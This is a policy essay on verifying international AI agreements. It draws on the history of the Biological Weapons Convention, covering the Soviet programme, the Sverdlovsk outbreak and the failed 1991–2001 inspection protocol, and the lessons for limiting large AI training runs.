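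The low grade for military integration may also be outdated. ORF Middle East points to NATO's 2024 strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, and to China's efforts to combine civilian and military biotechnology. If armies start using biology for much more than medicine and defence against germs, inspections will expose more military secrets than they would have in 1972.

### A very large training run

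Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They think inspectors would need to examine the inner workings of AI systems to tell which are military, and that states would refuse because the same algorithms could reveal secrets about other weapons and commercial products. Like Klyman and Piliero, they recommend rules on behaviour.

This forecast goes beyond their data, which exclude components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers, so none of their cases is an attempt to control computer chips. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects that AI is a general-purpose capability and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. The objection is strong against a ban on "AI weapons", but an agreement could cover only one activity, such as training.

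A training run of 10²⁶ operations is easy to find because of its physical size, but a military run can look exactly like a commercial one. Centrifuges making bomb-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Military and civilian development also overlap, because a developer can train a general model first and adapt it to military work later.

Deployment patterns help inspectors tell military models from civilian ones only if the armed forces train their models at separate sites, which their governments would be especially reluctant to open. Civilian systems can also be converted to military use quickly. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the broad abilities of foundation models, the general models on which developers build other products, make this conversion cheaper. A training run takes weeks or months, however, which gives inspectors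 time to notice it.

Low distinguishability matters much less if an agreement limits every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors then only have to tell training from other heavy computing, such as answering customers' questions. That is still difficult, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of "a large leap" between locating a data centre and determining how it is used. But inspectors could look for evidence in measurements of the chips' activity, without judging anyone's intentions.

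Training runs this large are integrated into civilian life in some respects but not others. Very few organisations carry them out, and each additional run is very expensive, though the cost is falling. In both respects they resemble uranium enrichment. But the finished model may have thousands of uses, and the data centre may do other work for other customers. A large run at a site that does little else is therefore closer to nuclear technology than to the dead zone, as long as the rule applies to both military and civilian runs.

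### A copied model in use

A copied model is much harder to inspect. It is a file on a few servers that look like any other company's. The expensive training is already over, so inspectors have little development to observe. Deployment often reveals nothing either, because an army planning fuel deliveries may ask a model much the same questions as a supermarket planning food deliveries. Converting it to military use may take only new instructions or a little extra training.

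AI is also highly integrated. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists drones, uncrewed ships and submarines, and systems for coordinating battles among the military equipment that already uses AI. Making another copy of a model costs almost nothing. This combination puts a copied model in the dead zone.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that the best way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few guarded and monitored places. If the weights leaked, inspectors would need to be able to search almost any server in a country, including those of its banks and army. A major power seems very unlikely to agree to this. Governments could still make rules about what people do with the model, but as with biological attacks, they would often learn of a violation only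 from the harm it caused.

### What inspectors could learn from an AI company

Even an inspection confined to training would carry risks. A company's best training methods may be simple enough for an inspector to remember. If algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a rival that learned a year's advances could gain about as much as from having six times as many chips. Inspectors might also find ways to steal the weights, or learn which power lines and cooling systems a saboteur should attack. If the company has military customers, inspectors could learn what those customers are doing.

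Even a developer that obeyed every rule would face these risks, as Baker notes about dual-use facilities in general. Refusing to admit inspectors would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's obstruction was.

The amount of access that inspectors need also depends on how much a cheat could gain. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side's acceptance that neither could get decisively ahead. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. In Coe and Vaynman's model, G would then be very large and states would need a great deal of monitoring. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and that controls could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. If governments came to see the race as self-defeating, G would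 be small and they could manage with less intrusive inspections. Past treaties can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what superintelligence would do for the country that built it.

Governments can limit the secrets that inspections expose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less unrelated activity. Chip-based checks that keep code and data hidden would also help, if engineers can make them work. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspecting civilian companies in countries with a free press should expose fewer state secrets than inspecting military sites in secretive countries, because fewer such secrets are nearby.

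That advantage shrinks as AI companies take on more military work. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the military drone maker Anduril works with OpenAI, and that the defence contractors Palantir and Lockheed Martin work with Microsoft and Meta. Governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before satellites became part of everyday military operations, and every later attempt to limit space weapons failed. If AI follows the same course, the longer governments wait, the harder it will be for them to open large training sites to inspectors.

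## A ban without inspectors: why states agreed to it and whether they kept it

Like the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the Biological Weapons Convention was agreed when the leading military powers thought they were giving up very little. Britain started the process in 1968 by suggesting to the disarmament committee in Geneva that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and it presented a draft treaty in July 1969. Armies had used chemical weapons on a huge scale in the First World War and still kept large stocks, so governments were unlikely to give them up without a way to check on one another. Few armies relied on biological weapons, so a treaty covering only those seemed achievable much sooner.

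British officials admitted that nobody knew how to verify such a treaty but thought a ban was worth having anyway. As a partial remedy, their draft let a country that suspected a biological attack on its people ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate. The United States and the Soviet Union left this provision out of the final text, which only allows members to complain to the Security Council.

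The Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries at first opposed negotiating separate bans on biological and chemical weapons, warning that a chemical ban would then be delayed. The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971, and that August it and the United States presented identical drafts of a biological weapons treaty. The warning was fair, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until 1993.

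### Why the United States gave up its germ weapons

By then President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme. On 25 November 1969, after a review by his National Security Council, he announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, limit itself to defensive research and support the British draft. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. He said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". According to his speechwriter William Safire, he reasoned privately that America would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

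Officials had practical objections too. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and wind or sunlight can ruin an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson added that biological weapons were cheap, so they could help poorer countries threaten the United States, which did not need them itself and would gain if everyone gave them up. Renouncing them was also politically useful to a government criticized for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

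American biological weapons had some technical merit, however. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, report that only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed ways of spreading biological agents on a large scale, and that the United States, Britain and France all abandoned biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. American officials put a low value on biological weapons largely because they had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

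Coe and Vaynman's model implies that states can accept an unverified ban on a weapon they value little, and the American case meets that condition. It also helped that the United States could cope with a rival that cheated. Cross and Carus add that states are even more eager to ban such weapons if signing improves their diplomatic standing. The model's condition explains American behavior well, but not Soviet behavior.

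### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Convention in April 1972. Around 1973 it began greatly expanding its biological weapons work, much of it in a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Cross and Carus say that the Soviet programme lasted more than six decades in all and employed tens of thousands of people, whereas most countries' programmes had fewer than 100 staff. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the programme's weapons included smallpox, a disease eradicated by the end of the 1970s.

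A state that wants a weapon can still sign an unverified ban, because it can cheat. The lack of inspectors made the treaty acceptable both to the United States, which had no use for the weapons, and to the Soviet Union, which kept making them. Whether a state wants the weapon is therefore a better guide to whether it will keep an unverified ban than to whether it will sign one.

It is less clear who in Moscow wanted the weapons, or what for. Evidence of a Soviet plan for using them in battle is so thin that historians doubt whether the army had one. Cross and Carus think that internal politics, bureaucracy and perceived threats did most to drive the few large military programmes. They add that influential scientists in several countries persuaded governments to start work with only a vague idea of how an army would use the results. Soviet biologists also had a professional reason to promote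 the weapons. They told the leadership that genetic techniques could produce better ones, and military money then helped them rebuild a science that had suffered badly under Stalin.

Suspicion also played a part in the Soviet programme. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. Inspectors could have visited the old American plants and reported what they found, though this might not have stopped a programme that supported so many careers.

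### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the failed visits

The outside world had an early clue in April 1979, when the accidental release at the military plant in Sverdlovsk caused an anthrax outbreak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980 the US government asked for an explanation under Article V, the treaty's consultation clause, and got the same answer. The KGB had taken hospital records, but two local pathologists kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria.

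Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, took a team to the city in 1992. They found that during the day on Monday 2 April 1979, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the military compound. Farm animals had died of anthrax further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way that day. The team published these findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak. An inspector with access to the hospital and the pathologists in 1979 might have traced the outbreak to the compound within weeks.

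Intelligence agencies did not make up for the lack of inspectors. The United States officially accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention in January 1984, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), but it had little idea of the scale of the Soviet program. Cross and Carus recall a former head of the US National Intelligence Council describing this as the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Two defectors supplied most of the missing information. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

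After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured four Biopreparat sites. The experts left convinced that the institutes had worked on weapons, which their hosts denied. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia confirmed that the programme had existed and promised that it was over. The next month Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the 1979 outbreak there, said that the military had caused it.

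That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, an arrangement known as the trilateral process. Western teams visited Russian civilian institutes in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited British and American sites in return, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. The agreement left military sites, which mattered more, until later. The three governments never agreed on terms for visiting them, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. The State Department says that the key military sites remain closed to outsiders, and that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

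The Russian army kept the visitors out of its laboratories, although few treaties have started from such favourable conditions. The Cold War had ended, Russia's president had admitted the violation, and defectors had told the visitors where to look.

### How many countries have had biological weapons

The Soviet programme was by far the largest violation of the Convention, but other countries have had biological weapons too. In *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)*, Carus (2017) counted 44 countries suspected of having had programmes, a count the Nuclear Threat Initiative cites. He concluded that 18 had never had a programme and three had considered one without going ahead. The other 23 had programmes, although that figure seems to include some that were only possible.

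Most of the 23 programmes did not break the treaty, because the countries had abandoned them by the time they joined. Japan carried out the only large-scale biological attacks on record, against China during the Second World War. The Western programmes had ended by about the time of Nixon's announcement. Cross and Carus put the peak at ten active programmes in the late 1970s, so at least 13 of the 23 were not running then. Most of those 13 had probably ended before the treaty existed, but a few started later.

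The peak came just after the Convention entered into force in 1975, which suggests that the treaty did not quickly change governments' minds. Not every programme of that period was a violation, however. Rhodesia, whose white-minority government used biological agents against guerrillas, was not a member. Iraq had signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War brought in UN inspectors. But South Africa had been a member since 1975 when it started a secret programme in 1981.

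The number of states suspected of having offensive programmes has since fallen. In April 2025 the United States accused only Russia and North Korea of having them. Cross and Carus point out that the total would still be historically low if it included Iran and China, about which Washington is less certain.

They also say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes, which weakens this evidence. The Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes ended largely because governments fell or changed, and historians learned much of what they know about such work only afterwards. The count for recent years may well rise as more governments lose power and their files become public.

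### What happens to an accusation

By Carus's count, 21 of the 44 countries suspected of running a biological weapons programme never had one. Suspicion alone is therefore a poor guide, and a treaty needs a way to clear wrongly suspected countries as well as catch violators. Members of the Convention have only twice called a formal meeting under Article V to hear an accusation.

Cuba called the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997. It accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, on the island from a State Department plane the previous October. The crew of a Cuban airliner had seen the plane release a mist, and the insects turned up on potato plants about two months later. The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke so that the airliner could see him. Governments met in Geneva in August, and several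 later sent written comments, most of which found no link between the flight and the insects. In December the meeting's British chairman reported that the subject was too technically complex, and too much time had passed, to reach a definite conclusion.

Five years later the United States accused Cuba. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said in 2002 that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. Intelligence analysts disagreed about the evidence and were still divided when the department published its 2005 compliance report. The department was more united about Russia, which it accused of still maintaining an offensive programme, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time.

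Russia called the second meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American money. The two governments replied that these were public health laboratories that the United States had helped make safer. The meeting, held in August and September, ended without agreement on whether they had answered Russia's questions.

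In October Russia became the first member to complain to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that the Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto. DisinfoWatch notes that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but UN officials also told the Council that they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

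In October 2022 Russia also accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect the three places Russia had named. On 3 November, a day after the Security Council vote, the agency reported that its inspectors had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity there. Biological inspectors would have had a harder job, because a public health laboratory normally keeps dangerous germs. But Ukraine had good reason to let them in, and they could have interviewed staff, read records and published their findings.

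Nobody has settled the biological accusation. On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, publicised American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. Her office's announcement, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), criticises risky research and poor oversight but does not allege a weapons programme. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, judged that the declassified material supported none of her allegations and said that two of the four slides came from a Russian disinformation briefing. According to the Kyiv Post, Russia soon claimed that its own findings proved Ukraine had violated the Convention.

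In October 2026 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that Moscow was still waiting for American answers, the state broadcaster RT reported in *МИД* (2026). By then Russia had also accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure in 2026 to submit its yearly report to other members as grounds for suspicion. A missing report is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, but without inspectors Germany has no authoritative way to rebut the charge.

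### What the United States says about other members

American officials publish their own judgements on whether other countries are keeping the treaty. The State Department's April 2025 report, which covers 2024, came to these conclusions:

| Country | Joined | American finding |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975 (as the Soviet Union) | Has an offensive programme and is violating the Convention |
| North Korea | 1987 | Has an offensive programme and is violating the Convention |
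| Iran | 1973 | Has not given up its intention to research offensive agents |
| China | 1984 | Has done research with possible weapons uses, and may not have eliminated an older programme |

Officials are most confident about Russia, which they believe absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. They point to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. The renovations are consistent with a weapons programme, but also with an effort to improve defences against disease.

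In the report, American officials say they have difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work on medicines and public health from work that the treaty would prohibit. They also don't know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep open the option of making weapons. They say China had a weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean that it continued for several years after China joined the treaty. China has never declared such a programme.

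These are one government's conclusions about its rivals, and most of the evidence is secret. Western intelligence on biological weapons has been wrong before. The Allies overestimated Germany's programme in the Second World War and missed the extent of Japan's. In 2003 the United States went to war partly over mobile germ laboratories that Iraq did not have. Russia can easily dismiss such findings, and in 2021 its foreign ministry called that year's American report "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

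The State Department had no discussions with Russia or Iran about these concerns in 2024, even though Article V commits members to consult. The United States has also never taken its case against Russia to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. It imposes sanctions instead, which it can do without proving its case to other governments.

Some accusers prefer to use the Chemical Weapons Convention. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs, and held the Kremlin responsible. Both the biological and chemical weapons treaties cover toxins, but Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, wants governments to pursue the case through the chemical one. She recommends inspections by the Organisation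 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and, if Russia refuses them, suspending its voting rights. The Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent inspections or penalty.

### Taboo or lack of usefulness

This is a poor record for a treaty, but it leaves out the attacks that have not happened. No army is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945. Nearly every country has joined the Convention, and no government now publicly defends having such weapons. Even governments that accuse one another of cheating agree that it would be wrong. Cross and Carus know of only two governments, the United States and Egypt, that ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were running.

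One explanation is that people find these weapons repulsive. The Convention's preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The political scientist Michelle Bentley has argued in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (2024) and in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that policymakers neglect this feeling. She wants them to formally recognise the taboo and build policy around it. If she is right, much of the Convention's effect has come from expressing and reinforcing a moral rule, which does not require inspectors.

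Cross and Carus disagree. They accept that the norm matters but think the weapons' lack of military usefulness almost certainly explains more of states' restraint. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, contagious ones may spread back to the attacker's own population, and no country has ever treated them as its most important weapon. The norm against them has come under growing strain in recent years, but the number of programmes has not risen. If the norm were the main restraint, we would expect some governments to have taken advantage of its weakness.

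Secret killings can help us compare the two explanations because biological agents are useful for them. A small dose of toxin can kill one person and leave doctors unsure of the cause. Cross and Carus report that most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services and concentrated on assassination. The killers have nearly always used toxins such as ricin and botulinum instead of infectious germs. The taboo evidently did not stop these governments when they had a practical use for the weapon, though it gave them a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

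Usefulness is probably the stronger explanation, but the two are hard to separate. Cross and Carus argue that biological weapons make a poor deterrent because a government would have to announce that it had them, which near-universal membership of the Convention makes politically impossible. An army that has to hide its germ weapons also has trouble training ordinary units to use them. The treaty may therefore have helped keep the weapons' value low, though it was already low when Nixon gave them up.

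Cross and Carus find no country that has started a biological weapons programme in response to allegations about another country's, despite years of Russian claims about American laboratories. If biological weapons had looked more valuable, fear of secret programmes could have done much more damage.

### Whether AI meets either condition

Advanced AI does not meet the condition that a banned technology have little value to states. Governments compete for it openly and treat leadership in it as prestigious, whereas they hide biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues expect any international agreement on AI to need verification because of this strategic value. The United States was also able to give up biological weapons because it had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up its most capable AI systems would have no obvious substitute.

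Some narrower rules might meet the condition. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Humans already make these decisions, and neither government seemed eager to replace them, so each could make the promise without inspecting the other. The agreement was only a political statement, but it resembles the 1972 bargain much more closely than a limit on training powerful models would.

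Chesterman's proposed ban on AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control is another that governments might accept without inspections, since none of them wants such a system. But the ban might restrict developers very little, because a developer that builds a dangerous system will usually believe that it can control it. Its government could sign the ban in good faith and let the work continue. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict developers far more, because it would cover systems that they and their governments do want. For the same reason, governments would be unlikely to trust one another to keep the cap without inspections.

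There is also no taboo against AI comparable to the one against spreading disease. Many people fear AI but also use it at work and at home, which makes general revulsion unlikely. A taboo could still form around particular uses. Campaigners have tried since 2013 to stigmatise weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and many governments support restrictions. Armies have kept developing these weapons because they expect them to be useful, much as security services kept using toxins.

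A ban that suits governments when they sign it may not suit them later. Genetic engineering gave Soviet biologists a new argument for germ weapons soon after Moscow signed the Convention, and AI is changing faster than biology did in the 1970s. A government that gave up an AI application it saw no use for could want it back within a few years, and without inspectors its rivals might not find out that it had changed its mind.

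## The failed attempt to add inspections, 1991–2001

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent ten years trying to add inspections to it. They began in September 1991, a few months after Iraq lost the Gulf War and Western experts toured the Soviet institutes. They stopped in August 2001, three weeks after the United States rejected a 210-page draft agreement that would have created an inspectorate.

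### What an inspector would have to establish

An inspector looking for a biological weapons programme needs to know which organisms a site holds, how much of them it has made, and why. Finding the organisms proves little by itself, since nearly all of them occur in nature.

Measuring quantities is also less informative for biological weapons than for other weapons. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) points out that a few kilograms of a biological agent, spread widely over a city, could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment in a single room could produce that much. A government doesn't need a stockpile either. It can keep a small starter culture, take over an ordinary factory when it decides to attack, and grow what it needs within days. An inspector could therefore visit a country that was nearly ready for biological warfare and find no weapons.

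Physical evidence may not last long. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that a government can now clean a facility's pipelines in minutes. Paperwork and staff memories are harder to erase, so much of an inspector's job would resemble auditing.

Because the ban depends on what the work is for, inspectors would also have to look for things that don't fit a site's stated purpose, such as a vaccine plant that sells no vaccine.

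William Carpenter, who represented American chemical companies in the negotiations on chemical weapons, estimated that if the difficulty of monitoring a nuclear treaty rated a one, a chemical treaty would rate between 10 and 100 and a biological one between 100 and 1,000. CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) quotes this estimate, which is only one expert's impression. Carpenter evidently didn't think biological inspections were hopeless, since he helped to design them.

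### The VEREX study

At the Convention's 1991 review conference, the United States blocked proposals to start negotiating inspections. According to Ward, American officials believed verification would be extraordinarily difficult at best, and that an international body certainly couldn't do it. As a compromise, members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible measures from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth.

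VEREX's *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures. Some would be carried out from a distance, such as surveying scientific publications, exchanging declarations and watching sites by satellite. Others would take place on site, including interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring by instruments. The experts considered how much information each measure would provide, whether it could distinguish prohibited from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets.

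The experts agreed that no single measure could show conclusively whether a state was complying. Some measures could not distinguish prohibited from permitted activities at all. Others depended on agreed lists of agents and quantities, which the experts thought would be hard to draw up.

The experts then examined five combinations of measures as examples. One combined declarations, information sharing between governments, satellite surveillance and visual inspection. In general they expected a combination to have the strengths and weaknesses of its parts, but some combinations did better. A declaration, for instance, gives inspectors something specific to check, and the prospect of a visit gives a government a reason to fill in the declaration properly. Other weaknesses remained however many measures the experts combined, and some combinations made the limitations worse.

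VEREX concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help strengthen the Convention. The experts also said that combining measures could improve the chances of telling prohibited work from permitted work. They did not say by how much, or recommend any particular combination, because their mandate did not include designing a system. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", which is a little harsh.

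### The draft protocol

In September 1994 a special conference of members set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to any member, to draft a legally binding agreement. Its mandate was to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The measures had to be reliable, but also cheap and as unintrusive as possible. *The Strengthened BTWC Protocol* (Dando, 1998) adds that the group had to protect commercial secrets and avoid any harm to research and industry.

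American policy had changed by then. Ward reports that President Clinton's officials still doubted that anyone could verify compliance with the Convention, but thought greater openness might deter cheating. The group included many governments with other aims, and it worked by consensus, so any of them could block an agreement.

The group began work in 1995. Six years later its draft was still full of square brackets around disputed passages, so on 30 March 2001 Tóth, who chaired these talks too, put forward his own compromise text. Brugger, in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, describes a permanent Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons with about 250 staff and a 51-member Executive Council. It would have had these tools:

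| Measure | What it involved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States would report their defence programmes and the sites most relevant to the Convention each year | Smaller defence facilities did not have to submit declarations |
| Random visits | Up to four staff would visit a declared site to check that its declaration was accurate | Two weeks' notice, and at most seven visits to any country in a year |
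| Clarification visits | Staff would try to resolve doubts about a declaration | The Council would have to vote to impose a visit if the host did not offer one |
| Facility investigations | Up to 25 people would examine a site suspected of a violation | A majority of the Council had to vote in favour, and the team had 84 hours |
| Field investigations | Up to 30 people would look into a suspected attack or a suspicious outbreak of disease | Voting rules varied, and the team had 30 days unless the host agreed to more |

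The organisation could make at most 120 visits of all kinds a year. Dando had estimated in 1998 that states would declare between 1,600 and 3,200 sites worldwide. At that rate, an average site would receive a visit every 13 to 27 years. Plants making medicines and antibiotics were exempt from random visits until at least the first review of the protocol, so they might wait even longer.

Dando uses an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, to explain why such rare visits could still be useful. The best place to hide a weapons programme is inside a legitimate laboratory, where the staff and equipment need no explanation. If inspectors may visit declared laboratories, a government has a reason to move the programme to a secret site. There it has to hide the work itself, not just its purpose, and if foreign intelligence finds the site, another state can ask for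 an investigation. All three measures have to work, because declarations and random visits only make legitimate sites less attractive to a cheat, and investigations are needed to make secret sites risky.

Investigations were a weak part of the draft. A host country could take up to 108 hours after notification to let a team into a suspected facility. It could cover equipment, refuse to provide samples and make the final decision on access, though it was supposed to offer other evidence of its innocence. Unlike a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, an investigation of a suspected facility could start only if a majority approved it. A majority also had to approve an investigation of a suspicious outbreak in another country, the kind of investigation the United States would have wanted after the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

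The rules were stronger for a country that believed it had been attacked. An investigation on its own territory would go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council objected.

### The American rejection and the replies to it

On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". In his speech, printed in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he explained why officials had rejected the whole approach.

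Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites, and they changed often. States would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of those. Since countries with more declared sites would receive more visits, most inspections would be in countries that were unlikely to be cheating. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide accurate and complete information.

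Mahley also justified the decision by saying that visits and declarations could expose secret work on defences against biological weapons and companies' commercial secrets. Another of his reasons was that some governments wanted members to dissolve the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which mainly Western countries coordinate their controls on exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. He said that the United States would never give up such controls in exchange for a protocol.

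Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory at Porton Down, answered him in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an issue of *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*. He thought Washington was judging the protocol by a new standard. The group's task was to strengthen the Convention, which had no declarations, visits or investigations of this kind. Even if a protocol missed some violations, it could be worth having if it made a potential cheat more worried about exposure.

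Pearson also disputed the draft's supposed drawbacks. The United States would receive no more than seven random visits a year, far fewer than the inspections that health and safety regulators already carried out. The draft did not abolish the Australia Group, and it required every member to review its own export controls. Pearson was right about what the text said on export controls, while Mahley was partly objecting to demands that Tóth had left out of it. Belgium, speaking for 26 European countries, also rejected the American view that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation.

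The objection about defence work became easier to understand on 4 September, when *The New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. As Pearson recounts, officials had planned to create an especially dangerous strain of anthrax, build a germ factory from equipment on open sale, and build and test a Soviet-designed germ bomb. Administration officials told the newspaper that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Pearson replied that declarations would not have required any secret details, and that other governments would have been less alarmed to learn of the work through them. His point about alarm is plausible for the factory and the anthrax research, but much less so for the germ bomb.

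### What drug companies feared

PhRMA, the main American trade association for drug companies, had opposed routine visits for years. In a 1998 position paper, quoted in BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, it warned that inspections could expose proprietary information, damage companies' reputations and raise the cost of medicines.

Some of these secrets were physical objects. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, and anyone who obtains a few living cells can grow more of them. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) mentions a 1999 American bill that recognised that one bacterial strain could represent a large share of a company's investment. Losing a strain during an inspection might cost billions of dollars.

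Anyone walking round a factory could learn other secrets. Mahley said that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of the market its owner expected, and the layout of its equipment could reveal why it was more efficient than its competitors. A company could cover its equipment, but a rival or hostile government might then ask what the company was hiding. Even a false accusation of making biological weapons could harm a company that sold vaccines.

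PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists both supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations, according to Klotz and colleagues, who included members of a PhRMA committee and scientists from the Federation. The two organisations disagreed about visits to sites that nobody suspected. The scientists considered these visits essential, but the companies thought the risk to their secrets and reputations outweighed the benefit. In a letter described by Seachrist, industry representatives also argued that such visits were unlikely to catch anyone.

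Both sides supported "managed access", under which a host may hide sensitive items but must make every reasonable effort to answer inspectors' questions another way. Managers could turn off computer screens, cover equipment or limit visitors' time in a room. The companies wanted a site's own managers, not government officials, to make these decisions, and the scientists agreed.

Governments had some evidence that managed access could protect secrets. During the VEREX study, the Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pilot plant for pharmaceuticals. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. This evidence is limited, because friendly governments ran the trials and judged the results themselves. It also doesn't show whether the inspectors could have discovered a hidden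 weapons programme.

More trials could have helped settle both questions. A 1999 US law required the government to run them at companies, universities and government sites, but CSIS found that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration had complied. In *The Pivotal Importance of a Technically Sound BWC Monitoring Protocol* (2001), the Stimson Center also called for thorough field tests before governments concluded a protocol, warning that an unreliable system could weaken the ban.

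In 2004, CSIS, a Washington research institute, brought together 14 experts with experience of the drug and biotechnology industries to plan such trials. Under their plan, inspectors would spend about five days at a site, looking for anything that made no scientific or commercial sense. They would examine the site's collection of microbes, take a sample of a finished product, interview staff and check records against one another. Companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the Convention.

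These experts thought that skilled inspectors could tell a real drug company from a front for a weapons programme. They found 16 similarities between their plan and inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration, which companies already accepted. They found only two respects in which theirs might be more burdensome, the size of the team and the length of the visit. But the Food and Drug Administration works for one government, whereas an international team might include citizens of a competitor's country. According to Pearson, the 2001 draft allowed for this by letting states exclude inspectors of particular nationalities. The CSIS plan shows that industry opinion was divided, but the experts didn't know whether the plan would work, so they wanted trials.

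### Why chemical companies had accepted inspectors

American chemical companies also had secrets, but they helped write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention. They hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, which CSIS says helped them and American officials decide that the methods were effective and tolerable. The companies also helped design the managed access rules that negotiators later copied almost word for word into the biological draft.

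Chemical companies also had commercial reasons to cooperate. The chemical treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined, so American companies stood to lose sales if their government stayed out. The biological protocol gave drug companies no comparable reason to want their government to join. Vaynman and Volpe point out that chemical companies had fewer valuable secrets left by the 1990s, which probably mattered too.

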